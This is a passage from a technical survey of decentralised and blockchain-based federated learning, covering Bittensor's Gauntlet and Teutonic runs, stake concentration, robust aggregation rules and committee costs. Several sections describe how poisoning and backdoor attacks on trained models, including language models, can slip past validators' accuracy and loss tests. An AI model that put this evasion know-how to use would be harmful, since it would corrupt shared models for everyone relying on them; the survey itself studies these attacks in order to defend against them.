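| Choosing the 15 contributors | The validator with the most stake |
| Supplying the saved model to new or restarted clients | The validator with the most stake |
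| Averaging the chosen updates | Each client, on its own copy of the model |

The validator with the most stake therefore had much of the power of a central server. Honest clients had to follow its list of contributors even if the list was bad, because a client that averaged different updates would drift from the validator's model and fail the synchronisation check. Other participants could repeat the loss tests, since they had access to the updates and the training text, but Lidin and colleagues describe no way for them to overrule the list. They call the arrangement a simplification and say that later versions could decentralise it. The Covenant-72B report also describes a single validator that selects the contributors, and mentions no vote on the selection.

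Both runs also depended on cloud storage. Covenant-72B used Cloudflare R2, where each client uploaded its updates for the others to download. This avoids having to connect home and office networks directly, and the storage service records when each file arrived. But an outage at Cloudflare could have stopped the exchange of updates even if every blockchain node had kept working.

### Who holds the stake

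Lui and Sun of FLock, the company behind FL Alliance, studied daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 Bittensor subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held most of the stake.

Most of these wallets had worked as miners, which do not score anyone, so the figures for validators are more relevant to Yuma consensus. Among validators, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The number of people in control could be smaller still, because one person can own several wallets. But a validator's stake includes coins that other holders have delegated to it and can move elsewhere.

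Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay correlated more strongly with their own stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their trust scores from validators (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. This conclusion is less certain for miners, because the formula for their pay includes the validators' stake but not their own. The correlation may exist because successful miners kept their earnings as stake.

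To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around the cap by spreading its coins over many wallets.

The data end just before February 2025, when Bittensor gave each subnet its own currency, so they do not describe subnet 3 during the Covenant-72B run. Ownership seems to have remained concentrated since then. In May 2026, Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* found that in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the coins in circulation.

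### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI, the company that ran subnet 3, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B report. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling a network that Steeves claimed he no longer ran, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Steeves had stopped new coins from going to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its own channels, shut down its subnet infrastructure and timed coin sales to put pressure on the company. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

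Steeves, also a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, denied this the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he wrote that he could not suspend payments to a subnet and had sold coins as any holder could. He said the sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and explained that the three subnets had not been running. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts he described as honest criticism, and said he did not know what the claim about infrastructure meant.

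The two accounts of the payments may be partly compatible. Gaspar explains that since November 2025 a subnet's share of new TAO has depended on how much TAO investors move into or out of it. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. But the formula averages these flows over about 87 days, so small sales should have had little immediate effect.

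Steeves did not answer the broader claim that he controlled the three-person group in charge of upgrades. Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that this group, called the Triumvirate, exists. Its three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network. Any two keys are enough to change the blockchain's software, which Bittensor's documentation calls a "centralized model". Two keyholders could therefore change Yuma consensus, regardless of how stake is distributed. This does not prove that Steeves personally controls the keys, and none of Dare's four specific allegations concerned tampering with updates or scores.

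Covenant AI sold all its subnet coins as it left, and their prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. Gaspar, who discloses that he stands to benefit from greater interest in Bittensor, writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations. Dare said that the team would continue its work elsewhere. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that some people connected with Templar's distributed training have moved towards the OpenAgents network.

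Bittensor plans to change how it governs itself. In February 2026, Steeves aimed for full decentralisation by the end of the year. *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization* (Miller, 2026) reports that by June the target had moved to December 2027. Under the new system, elected or appointed groups would review the Triumvirate's proposals. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, warns that the system is not yet in use and that the review stage will provide no check until those groups have members.

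### Subnet 3 after Gauntlet

Four days after Covenant AI left, Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily, a news site for the Bittensor community. Each client now trains a complete model, starting from the current best one, and submits it as a challenger. A winning challenger becomes the new "king", and the other clients then train from it. The subnet no longer combines updates. It resembles the pools in Proof of Federated Learning, where one candidate wins and the system discards the rest.

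dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the first contest, which ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. The evaluator tested both models on the same sequences of text and calculated the challenger's improvement on each one. It then resampled these improvements 10,000 times to estimate how much the average might vary by chance. The challenger won only if a cautious lower estimate of its improvement exceeded 0.0015. Of 2,163 duels, challengers won 203.

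The test sequences depended partly on the hash of the block containing the submission, so a client could not know them when it finished training. The pool of test text contained more than four trillion tokens, far too many for a model with 8.6 billion parameters to memorise. Teutonic thus avoids the test-set leaks that weaken ZKPoT and Resilient Federated Chain.

The resulting model scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters. In describing the model, the developers do not name the 12 datasets or report whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, so part of the gain could come from training on those questions. The best model was the 191st winner. Twelve later challengers also won their duels, but none produced a better final model, perhaps because the mixture of test data changed during the contest.

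Teutonic gives a backdoor an easier route than Gauntlet does. Gauntlet averages a malicious client's update with others, 15 or 20 in total, but in Teutonic a client that improves the model slightly and adds a hidden behaviour replaces the entire global model. Every later challenger then starts from that version. The duel measures only loss on ordinary text, and the developers report no test for backdoors. They have since prepared a larger contest, which according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* starts from an untrained model with 110 billion parameters.

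## Whether consensus adds robustness to statistical aggregation

Gauntlet's lead validator could run its loss tests on an ordinary server, and almost any validation rule in the earlier systems could run on one too. This raises the question of what a consensus protocol adds when the clients are malicious.

### The same rule gives the same model

Suppose an honest server receives a set of updates $U_t$ in round $t$ and computes the next model with a fixed rule $R$, such as the median or Krum:

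$$w_{t+1} = R(w_t, U_t)$$

A group of nodes can replace the server. If the honest nodes start from the same model, agree on the same $U_t$ and compute $R$ exactly, they get the same $w_{t+1}$ as the server would. They then start the next round from the same model, so their models match the server's throughout training. A malicious client therefore does as much damage to the model as it would with a single server.

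Consensus would prevent a dishonest server or other aggregator from publishing a false result. Protection against dishonest clients comes from the statistical aggregation rule.

A blockchain network and a central server differ in robustness if they work with different information. The network could do better if its nodes have data, computation or records that the server lacks. It could do worse if attackers take over a committee or slow messages keep honest updates out of the agreed set.

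Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*, separate checking a model's origin from checking its behaviour. Nodes exchange models only with their neighbours. Some nodes also collect signed records of who passed which model to whom, and use them to agree on which models have a valid origin. Taherpour and Wang write that the agreement step "does not certify that a model is semantically safe". Each node then tests the certified models privately and leaves out any that behave oddly. These tests would work equally well on a list of models from a trusted server.

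RollupFL's results also fit the argument, since its ledger barely changed accuracy under attack.

### How much agreement learning needs

Training doesn't even require nodes to agree exactly. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, proved that collaborative learning is equivalent to a weaker problem, averaging agreement. Honest nodes start with different vectors $x$ and exchange messages until they hold vectors $y$ that satisfy

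$$\Delta(y) \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert \bar{y} - \bar{x} \rVert \le C\,\Delta(x)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any two honest nodes' vectors, a bar marks the average over honest nodes, and $N$ sets the precision. If the vectors start up to 8 apart, $N = 3$ brings them within 1 of each other. The nodes' models stay close but don't have to be identical.

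The constant $C$ limits how far attackers can shift the average. With $f$ malicious and $h$ honest nodes, no algorithm that tolerates arbitrary message delays can achieve a $C$ below $2f/h$, which is 6/7 for three malicious and seven honest nodes. The guaranteed error of the trained model grows with $C$ and with the differences between honest nodes' gradients, so attackers can do much more damage when data are non-IID. An attacker can always pose as an honest node with unusual data, and the theory already gives nodes their own data, so testing updates on that data does not remove the limit.

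El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for $n$ nodes, of which up to $f$ are attackers. In the first, each node averages the most tightly clustered subset of the vectors it receives, which requires $n \ge 6f+1$. The second uses a trimmed mean and a broadcast protocol that stops a node from sending different vectors to different recipients. It requires only $n \ge 3f+1$, which is the best possible bound. With ten nodes, the first algorithm tolerates one attacker and the second tolerates three.

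Payments and expulsions need exact agreement, because a client either loses its deposit or keeps it. But a system that only trains a model can work without exact agreement.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, found that several known methods lack guarantees for approximating the geometric median. In one popular method, each node chooses a point in the convex hull of every sufficiently large subset of the vectors. For a model with $d$ parameters, this method needs more than $d+1$ nodes to tolerate even one attacker, so a model with a million parameters would need over a million nodes. They also proved that the distance between Krum's output and the geometric median of the honest nodes' vectors has no bound of the kind they sought.

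In their own method, each node drops the extreme values of each parameter separately, which leaves a box of plausible vectors. The node intersects this box with another that contains the geometric medians of all large subsets, and sends the midpoint to the others in the next exchange. The result is within a factor of $2\sqrt{d}$ of their benchmark for the unavoidable error, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a million parameters that factor is 2,000, so the guarantee is loose for large models. In tests on non-IID data with ten clients, one of them Byzantine, the method reached over 78% accuracy in every setting.

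### Rejecting harmful updates on a server

Statistical aggregation rules can fail with far fewer malicious clients than their formal limits allow. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) designed attacks against specific rules. The attacker computes updates that push the global model as far as possible in the opposite direction from honest training. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, this raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier trained with Krum from 14% to 72%.

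Fang and colleagues then gave the server 100 labelled validation examples. For each update, the server aggregates once with it and once without it, and compares the two models' error rates or losses. It discards the updates with the worst effect, and the number discarded equals the assumed maximum number of attackers. The table gives the global model's error. The attack in the first row targets Krum, and the attack in the other two targets the trimmed mean.

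| | No attack | Attack | Attack, rejection by error | Attack, rejection by loss | Attack, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Rejection by loss fully repaired the trimmed mean and the median, but Krum remained badly damaged. Rejection by error made the median worse, probably because it removed honest updates. Adding one update to a hundred seldom changes the predicted label of any of 100 test images, so error rates give little information, while the loss responds to much smaller changes. BFLC and VBFL avoid part of this problem because they test each client's model on its own, which makes the effect of an attack larger.

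Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already used loss to score individual updates. For an update $u$ to a model $x$, with learning rate $\gamma$, the score is

$$\text{Score}(u, x) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the loss on a small random sample and $\rho$ sets a penalty for size. If an honest update lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.95 and its penalty is 0.005, it scores 0.045. A reversed update of the same size that raises the loss to 2.06 scores −0.065. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. Gauntlet's LossScore is nearly the same formula without the size penalty.

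Zeno can work with a single honest client if $b$, the number of updates the server discards, is at least the number of faulty clients. The server draws its test examples after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot fit their updates to those examples. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, using only four images for each score. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule tested that kept training from collapsing. In the non-IID tests, however, the server could sample from the entire dataset, which it could not do if the clients' data were private.

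### FLTrust and the value of 100 clean examples

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, reduced the server's data to about 100 clean examples. The server trains on them in each round, which gives it an update $g_0$ of its own. It then weights every client's update $g_i$ by how closely its direction matches:

$$TS_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

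Suppose the server's update is (1, 0). An honest client's update of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with it, so the server shrinks the client's update to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a weight of 0.6. A reversed update of (−50, 0) gets a weight of zero. If an attacker sends (60, −80), the server shrinks it to (0.6, −0.8), which removes the advantage of its size, but still gives it the same weight as the honest client's update.

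The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. The last row gives the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

| | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Attack fitted to Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Attack fitted to trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
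| Attack fitted to FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Backdoor success | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The median failed when a fifth of the clients were malicious, although it formally tolerates almost half. FLTrust's error rate stayed within four percentage points of that of plain averaging without an attack. On IID MNIST, its error was 4% when 60% of the clients mounted an attack tailored to it. The server's small dataset could not have produced these results alone. On non-IID MNIST, a model trained only on that dataset had a 21% error, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

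The backdoor result is limited evidence of FLTrust's robustness because the attackers multiplied their updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust cancels that scaling. A patient attacker who sends normal-sized updates in roughly the direction of the server's update would keep most of their weight in the aggregate. FLTrust also requires the server's examples to be clean and to resemble the clients' data fairly closely.

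A committee could run FLTrust on the same 100 examples and get the same model. These results support using a small trusted dataset more than they support replacing the server.

### Validators' private data and repeated training

Validating updates across a network may add robustness because the participants hold more varied test data than a single server could easily collect, but this benefit does not require a blockchain. For example, five hospitals can test an update on five different patient populations without moving any scans. A server could send the update to the same hospitals and take the median of their scores. If the hospitals signed and published those scores, anyone could check that the server had calculated the median correctly.

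Another possible addition is to have several clients do the same work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention two methods, Draco and Detox, which do this with a trusted server. In the simplest version, three clients compute a gradient on the same batch, and the server accepts the answer that at least two of them give. A single dishonest client cannot change the result, even when the batch is unusual. But the clients must share data, so hospitals could not use this approach for private scans. Gauntlet could, since all its training text is public, but each batch would take three times as much computation.

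Resilient Federated Chain's pools provide a looser kind of redundancy, because their clients have different data and even honest pools produce different models.

### Remembering past conduct in the Delft design

Validators can also judge a client by its record. *DFL* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this without global consensus. Each node sends its model to its neighbours, which test it on their own data and return signed receipts recording its accuracy. The node stores these receipts in its own chain as proof of what it contributed. Nodes do not have to agree on a single model.

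A node collects several models from its neighbours and averages them, weighting each by the model's accuracy times the sender's reputation. The node's next model is half this average and half its own previous model. Reputations range from 0 to 1, and the sender of the least accurate model loses 0.05. Nodes do not share these reputations with each other.

Tian and colleagues simulated ten nodes learning to recognise MNIST digits. When malicious nodes trained on images of random noise, accuracy could still exceed 90%, even with non-IID data. When they sent random parameters instead, reputation stopped the attack on IID data but failed in all three non-IID settings. In one of these settings, each node had images of only two digits, so an honest model could recognise about 20% of all test images, against about 10% for random guessing. This small gap made it hard to tell honest nodes from malicious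 ones by accuracy.

The penalty also applies when nobody is attacking. If a node has four honest neighbours that each start with a reputation of 1, one of them still loses 0.05 in each iteration. If the penalties fall evenly, all four reach zero after 80 iterations, and the node then returns to plain averaging. Tian and colleagues describe their reputation rule as a demonstration and leave better rules to future work.

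The simulator had no blockchain, so its resistance to attacks came from accuracy tests, reputation and averaging. A server could keep the same records, but a shared ledger is more useful when clients want shared reputation records and don't trust anyone to maintain them. A client's past conduct is also a poor guide to its next update if different clients misbehave at different times, so Zeno scores every update afresh.

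### What deposits can deter

Financial penalties give clients a reason not to attack in the first place. Suppose a successful attack is worth $G$, validators catch the attacker with probability $q$, and a caught attacker gains nothing and loses a deposit $D$. The attack pays on average unless

$$D > \frac{1-q}{q}\,G$$

If $G$ is 1,000 tokens and validators catch 90% of attacks, a deposit of 112 tokens is enough. If they catch only 5%, the deposit must exceed 19,000 tokens. With a deposit of 19,000, a 1% chance of a wrongful penalty costs honest clients an average of 190 tokens each per round. No deposit can deter a backdoor that the validators never detect.

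Financial penalties require someone to hold participants' deposits, and a smart contract can do so without a bank or a trusted coordinator. The case for a blockchain is therefore stronger for penalties than for private test data or reputation, although a consortium could also fine its members under an ordinary legal contract. There is little evidence that penalties improve the model. Dong and colleagues tested slashing together with a vote that rejected bad averages, so their results do not separate the two effects. Part of the benefit may have come from expelling attackers, which a server can do without taking deposits.

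### Attacks that pass an accuracy test

The harm that an accuracy test can miss is easy to estimate. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on some group of inputs, and $s$ the group's share of the test data. An attack that makes every prediction for this group wrong and changes nothing else lowers the measured accuracy by $sa$. A validator that tolerates a drop of $\tau$ will accept it whenever

$$s \le \frac{\tau}{a}$$

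If validation tolerates a drop of five percentage points from an accuracy of 90%, an attacker can make the model wrong on every case in a group that makes up less than 5.6% of the test data. That group could be all the patients with a rare disease. A backdoor is the extreme case, since the test data normally contains no images with the trigger.

More honest validators would reduce errors due to chance, but if none of them has an image with the trigger, they can all honestly vote for the backdoored model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar objection to MOZI, a system that filters updates by loss. An attacker can craft a model that has low loss on the honest nodes' limited data but is still harmful.

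Attackers may also target the validation test. Rangwala and colleagues describe a protocol called Proof of Quality, in which the client whose model is most accurate on a shared validation set leads the round. They warn that attackers could poison the validation data or craft parameters that inflate their scores.

Recent experiments cover only part of this problem. Krum stopped the backdoors in Resilient Federated Chain's 2026 tests without help from the pools. It is unclear which test caught the more adaptive backdoor in FLock's 2025 experiment. Taherpour and Wang report high detection rates for invalid model origins among up to 100 nodes, some Byzantine and others resending old updates. A valid origin is not evidence against a backdoor, so their design also includes a private audit.

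The experiments on BFLC, VBFL and Resilient Federated Chain did not include an attacker who optimised an update against the validators' test and threshold, as Fang and colleagues did against aggregation rules. These systems' success against noise or flipped labels is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker.

### A committee without a blockchain

*A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2021) keeps BFLC's elected committee but does not use a blockchain. In its system, CMFL, committee members train on their own data and score each client by the inverse of the average squared distance between its update and the members' updates. The committee averages the highest-scoring updates, for example the top 40%. Clients near the middle of the ranking, rather than the top scorers,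 form the next committee so that the first committee's preferences do not perpetuate themselves.

The members share their scores and use a vote modelled on PBFT. A randomly chosen member proposes the list of accepted clients, the others recompute it, and a simple majority of matching replies decides the outcome. The proposer then sends the new model to everyone. Che and colleagues describe no way for clients to check that this is the model the committee approved, so a dishonest proposer could have the same power as a dishonest server.

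The CMFL experiments used handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare's plays, all with non-IID data. A tenth of the clients were malicious and shrank their updates, replaced them with zeros or reversed them. CMFL was more accurate than the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum. This is better evidence than a comparison with plain averaging, and it suggests that the committee members' own updates are a useful reference, much like the server's update in FLTrust.

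CMFL also tolerated a few malicious committee members, but because it averages the members' reports, it is vulnerable to members who lie about particular clients. Suppose four honest members report a distance of 1 for an honest client and 100 for a malicious one. A fifth member reports 1,000 for the honest client and almost 0 for its accomplice. The averages are then about 201 and 80, so the malicious client ranks higher. The medians would still be 1 and 100. The malicious members in the experiments apparently did not lie in this way, since malicious clients still got low scores.

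Che and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the model's expected loss $F$ can be from its minimum $F^*$ after $T$ rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T)] - F^* \le \frac{B}{T+\gamma} + \frac{8L\Gamma}{3\mu}\Big(\frac{\varphi_{max}}{\varphi_{min}} - 1\Big)$$

The first term shrinks as training continues. The second, which generally does not shrink, depends on how much the clients' data differ, measured by $\Gamma$, and on how the committee selects updates, which affects the ratio of the two $\varphi$ values. $B$, $\gamma$, $L$ and $\mu$ are constants.

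This proof covers only honest training, with no term for malicious clients. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which the neural networks in the experiments do not have. Che and colleagues leave backdoor attacks to future work.

### The chance that attackers win a committee

A committee protects the model only while honest members control it. Suppose a system draws $k$ validators at random from $N$ nodes, $M$ of them malicious. The chance that attackers get more than half of the seats is

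$$P = \sum_{i > k/2} \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{N-M}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

VBFL's experiments had 20 nodes, three of them malicious, and five validators. The attackers have a majority only if all three become validators. The other two seats can go to any of the 17 honest nodes, so 136 of the 15,504 possible committees, or 0.9%, have a malicious majority. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such committee is $1 - (1 - 0.00877)^{100}$, or about 59%.

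The table repeats the calculation for a network of 200 nodes.

| Nodes | Malicious | Validators | Malicious majority in one round | At least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 (15%) | 5 | 0.9% | 59% |
| 200 | 30 (15%) | 5 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 200 | 30 (15%) | 15 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 200 | 60 (30%) | 5 | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 60 (30%) | 15 | 4.3% | 99% |
| 200 | 60 (30%) | 45 | 0.06% | 6% |

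A larger network does not help by itself. With five validators and 15% of nodes malicious, the risk per round is almost three times as high with 200 nodes as with 20. Larger committees greatly reduce this risk, but they have to test more updates and exchange more messages.

In a system that accepts updates by simple majority, attackers who hold most of a committee's seats can reject every honest update. If 30 of 200 nodes are attackers and the committee has five members, at least 25 attackers are outside it, so the attackers on the committee can also approve a backdoored model from one of the others. In BFLC, the attackers could then keep control of later committees, and in the scheme by Dong and colleagues, they could take honest participants' deposits.

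A stricter rule requiring four of five votes would prevent VBFL's three attackers from approving an update without an honest vote. However, any two attackers on the committee could block honest updates, and at least two are on it in 14% of rounds.

A single server, if honest, is safe in all 100 rounds, whereas drawing a random committee each round brings a new risk that dishonest members will control it. Replacing the server with a committee of five therefore makes sense only if the participants think the server is more likely to cheat than dishonest members are to control a committee.

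### What the experiments compared

The table sets out the evidence for eleven designs. The fourth column names the strongest alternative that the researchers tested under attack.

| System | Validation rule | Attackers | Strongest baseline | Malicious validators tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscotti | Multi-Krum | Flipped labels | Plain averaging | Yes, approving accomplices |
| BlockDFL | Accuracy, then Krum | Flipped labels | Biscotti | Yes, reversing votes |
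| Fantastyc | Median | Reversed and enlarged updates | Plain averaging | Not in the accuracy tests |
| BFLC | Median of reported accuracies | Noise | Coordinate-wise median | Yes, inflating accomplices' scores |
| BRFL | Accuracy of clusters | Noise, reversed updates | Krum | No separate test |
| VBFL | Votes on accuracy | Noise | Plain averaging | Yes, reversing votes |
| Dong and colleagues' scheme | Votes on the average | Wrong labels | Plain averaging | Yes, in a separate test |
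| Resilient Federated Chain | Robust rule, then accuracy | Flipped labels, backdoors | Krum and Bulyan without pools | No |
| ZKPoT | Proven accuracy | False accuracy claims | No median or Krum | No |
| CMFL | Distance from members' updates | Shrunken, zero and reversed updates | Multi-Krum | Yes |
| DFL | Accuracy and reputation | Noisy data, random models | Plain averaging | No |

Five of the eleven use only plain averaging as a baseline, which a single malicious client can defeat. Their results show that some filtering is better than none. BFLC, BRFL and CMFL beat established robust rules, but they also used labelled data or updates from committee members, which the baselines did not have. A fairer comparison would be with Zeno or FLTrust, using the same data.

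The malicious validators in these experiments mostly followed simple scripts, such as reversing every vote. They did not wait until they had a majority, which is when a false vote does the most damage. A direct test of consensus would run the same rule on an honest server and on a network of validators, with identical updates and attacks. It would then corrupt the server in one case and some validators in the other.

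## What the systems cost and whom participants must trust

Replacing a server with a network of validators adds work. The amount depends mainly on the number of updates in a round ($U$), validators ($V$), test examples ($T$) and model parameters ($d$).

### The work of testing every update

If each of $V$ validators tests each of $U$ updates on $T$ examples, a round takes $U \times V \times T$ evaluations, where one evaluation means running one model on one example. VBFL's experiments had 12 updates, five validators and the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, or 12 × 5 × 10,000 = 600,000 evaluations a round. The 12 clients each trained on 3,000 images for five epochs, or 12 × 3,000 × 5 = 180,000 training examples in all. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as testing on it, so checking the updates took slightly more than producing them.

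Krum needs only the distance between each pair of updates, and 12 updates form 66 pairs. In a simple network that uses each parameter once per example, an evaluation takes about $2d$ operations and a distance about $3d$. The accuracy tests therefore take about 1.2 million × $d$ operations and Krum about 200 × $d$, or one six-thousandth as many. If all five validators run Krum, the tests still take 1,200 times as many operations. Krum's work grows with the square of the number of updates, but it would equal the work of the tests only at about 13,000 updates a round.

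Sending each of $U$ updates to each of $V$ validators takes $U \times V$ transfers, here 60 instead of the 12 a single server needs. The table is based on an assumed size of four bytes per parameter.

| | 100,000 parameters | 25 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.4 MB | 100 MB | 4 GB |
| 12 updates to one server | 4.8 MB | 1.2 GB | 48 GB |
| 12 updates to five validators | 24 MB | 6 GB | 240 GB |
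| Krum, run once | 20 million operations | 5 billion | 200 billion |
| Accuracy tests | 120 billion operations | 30 trillion | 1,200 trillion |

Using 100 test images instead of 10,000 would cut the evaluations to 6,000, but chance errors of about three percentage points could then hide a moderately harmful update. Giving each update to only one validator, as BytoChain does, divides the tests and the traffic by five, but a single dishonest validator can then approve a bad update.

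### Waiting for votes and blocks

Consensus adds many short messages. With $n$ nodes, PBFT's three phases take $(n-1) + (n-1)^2 + n(n-1) = 2n(n-1)$ messages per decision, or 24 for four nodes, 480 for 16 and 19,800 for 100. If the messages contain hashes instead of models, they use little bandwidth, and the main overhead is the time nodes spend waiting for them.

Ren and Yan (2021), in *Latency Analysis of Consortium Blockchained Federated Learning*, modelled this wait for a group of companies that know one another. Each company runs a peer, which tests every update against an accuracy threshold before PBFT begins. They estimate the consensus time as

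$$T_{consensus} = \frac{b}{\mu - \lambda} + \frac{4f}{\lambda} + \frac{4f+2}{\mu}$$

where $b$ is the number of updates in a block, $f$ the number of faulty peers the system tolerates, $\lambda$ the rate at which updates arrive and $\mu$ the rate at which a peer processes them. Suppose a block holds 12 updates, two arrive each second and a peer can process ten a second. With four peers ($f = 1$), consensus takes 1.5 + 2 + 0.6 = 4.1 seconds. With 16 peers ($f = 5$), it takes 13.7 seconds, mostly spent waiting for votes.

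The formula probably understates the delay. At two updates a second, 12 updates take six seconds just to arrive, yet the first term allows only 1.5 seconds for collecting and checking them. Ren and Yan also assume that votes arrive at the same rate as updates, although votes are much shorter. They report errors below 3.1% compared with four-peer results from an earlier study of Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform for known members, but those results apparently concern ordinary transactions. They conclude that consensus is the bottleneck, especially the wait for updates to be ordered. That may be true for the logistic regression they chose, which trains quickly, but may not be for large neural networks.

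Public chains are slower. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, recorded the hashes of updates on the test networks of Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, and Arbitrum, a rollup that runs transactions separately and posts compressed records to Ethereum. The median transaction took 10.6 seconds on Ethereum's test network and 1.2 seconds on Arbitrum's. Training their small model took about five seconds per round, so clients on Ethereum would spend longer waiting than training.

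A single block may not be enough, because nodes can still switch to a longer chain. Balla and Lalis therefore have participants wait for $k$ further blocks, and approximate the length of a round as

$$L \approx (B + k)\,\frac{\Delta}{p}$$

where $B$ is the number of steps that each need a block, $\Delta$ the length of a time slot and $p$ the chance that a slot produces a block. With three steps, six confirmations, 12-second slots and $p = 0.4$, a round takes four and a half minutes. This would ruin a system that trains for five seconds, but would matter less in one like Covenant-72B, whose clients trained for 20 minutes per round.

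### Storing models or hashes

A 25-million-parameter image classifier such as ResNet-50 takes up about 100 MB, while public blockchains generally limit transactions to hundreds of kilobytes, as Rangwala and colleagues point out. A system can split the model across many blocks, but each piece adds overhead. In an example from *LiteChain* (2025), a 26.3 MB file grew to 147.24 MB when divided among signed blocks.

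Every full node also keeps its own copy. Twelve updates and one global model per round, at 100 MB each, add up to 130 GB over 100 rounds, so 16 nodes would together store about 2 TB. Storing only a 32-byte hash of each of those 1,300 files would take 42 KB per node. Hashes are also better for privacy. *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that malicious participants can use updates on a transparent chain to infer private data, and that nobody can easily delete those updates later.

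Storing only hashes makes the files' availability a separate problem. Fantastyc's signed proofs address it, while Balla and Lalis simply assume reliable storage.

### What a smart contract charges

Ethereum and similar chains charge for computation and storage in units called gas, whose price varies. These fees make on-chain learning impractical for all but small models. In *Blockchain-based Framework for Scalable and Incentivized Federated Learning* (2025), submitting and aggregating models on-chain became impractical at around 100,000 parameters, while the cost of registering clients and paying rewards did not depend on model size.

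Recording hashes is much cheaper. Tertulino and colleagues used about 469,000 gas for ten clients in one round. AuditFL used 829.7 million gas for 200 clients over 12 rounds, about seven times as much per client per round, because its clients also reserve places, lock deposits and claim payments. Mantegazine, Leidemer and Geyer (2026), in *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces*, measured about 3.8 million gas for each client a buyer hires. Most of this is fixed, because their system creates a new contract for each client. The average cost per round falls to twice the recurring cost only after about 20 rounds, so shorter training runs cost more per round.

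With a state channel, participants don't have to pay transaction fees for every round. They lock their deposits on the chain, exchange signed records among themselves, and return to the chain only to settle the final result or a dispute. In *FLock* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a design separate from the company FLock's products, opening and closing a channel used 227,815 gas with seven aggregators and 558,904 gas with 37. At the prices given in the paper, the smaller channel costs about $3.17, not the reported $4.14. Agreement inside the channel took between 0.6 and 13.4 seconds, depending on the number of aggregators.

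The table converts all these figures at the prices that Tertulino and colleagues use: $3,000 per ether (Ethereum's currency), and 20 billionths of an ether per unit of gas on Ethereum or 0.1 billionths on a rollup. It leaves out the rollup's fee for posting data to Ethereum.

| | What the fee covers | Ethereum | Rollup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertulino and colleagues | Hashes from 10 clients, 100 rounds | $2,812 | $14 |
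| Balla and Lalis | Hashes, deposits and rewards for 200 clients, 12 rounds | $49,800 | $249 |
| Mantegazine and colleagues | One hired client, whole task | $228 | $1.14 |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | Channel with 37 aggregators, any number of rounds | $34 | $0.17 |

The channel is cheap because the chain no longer records each round. Outsiders can see the final settlement, but not which updates the participants accepted before it.

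### Proof-of-Data: training first, accounting later

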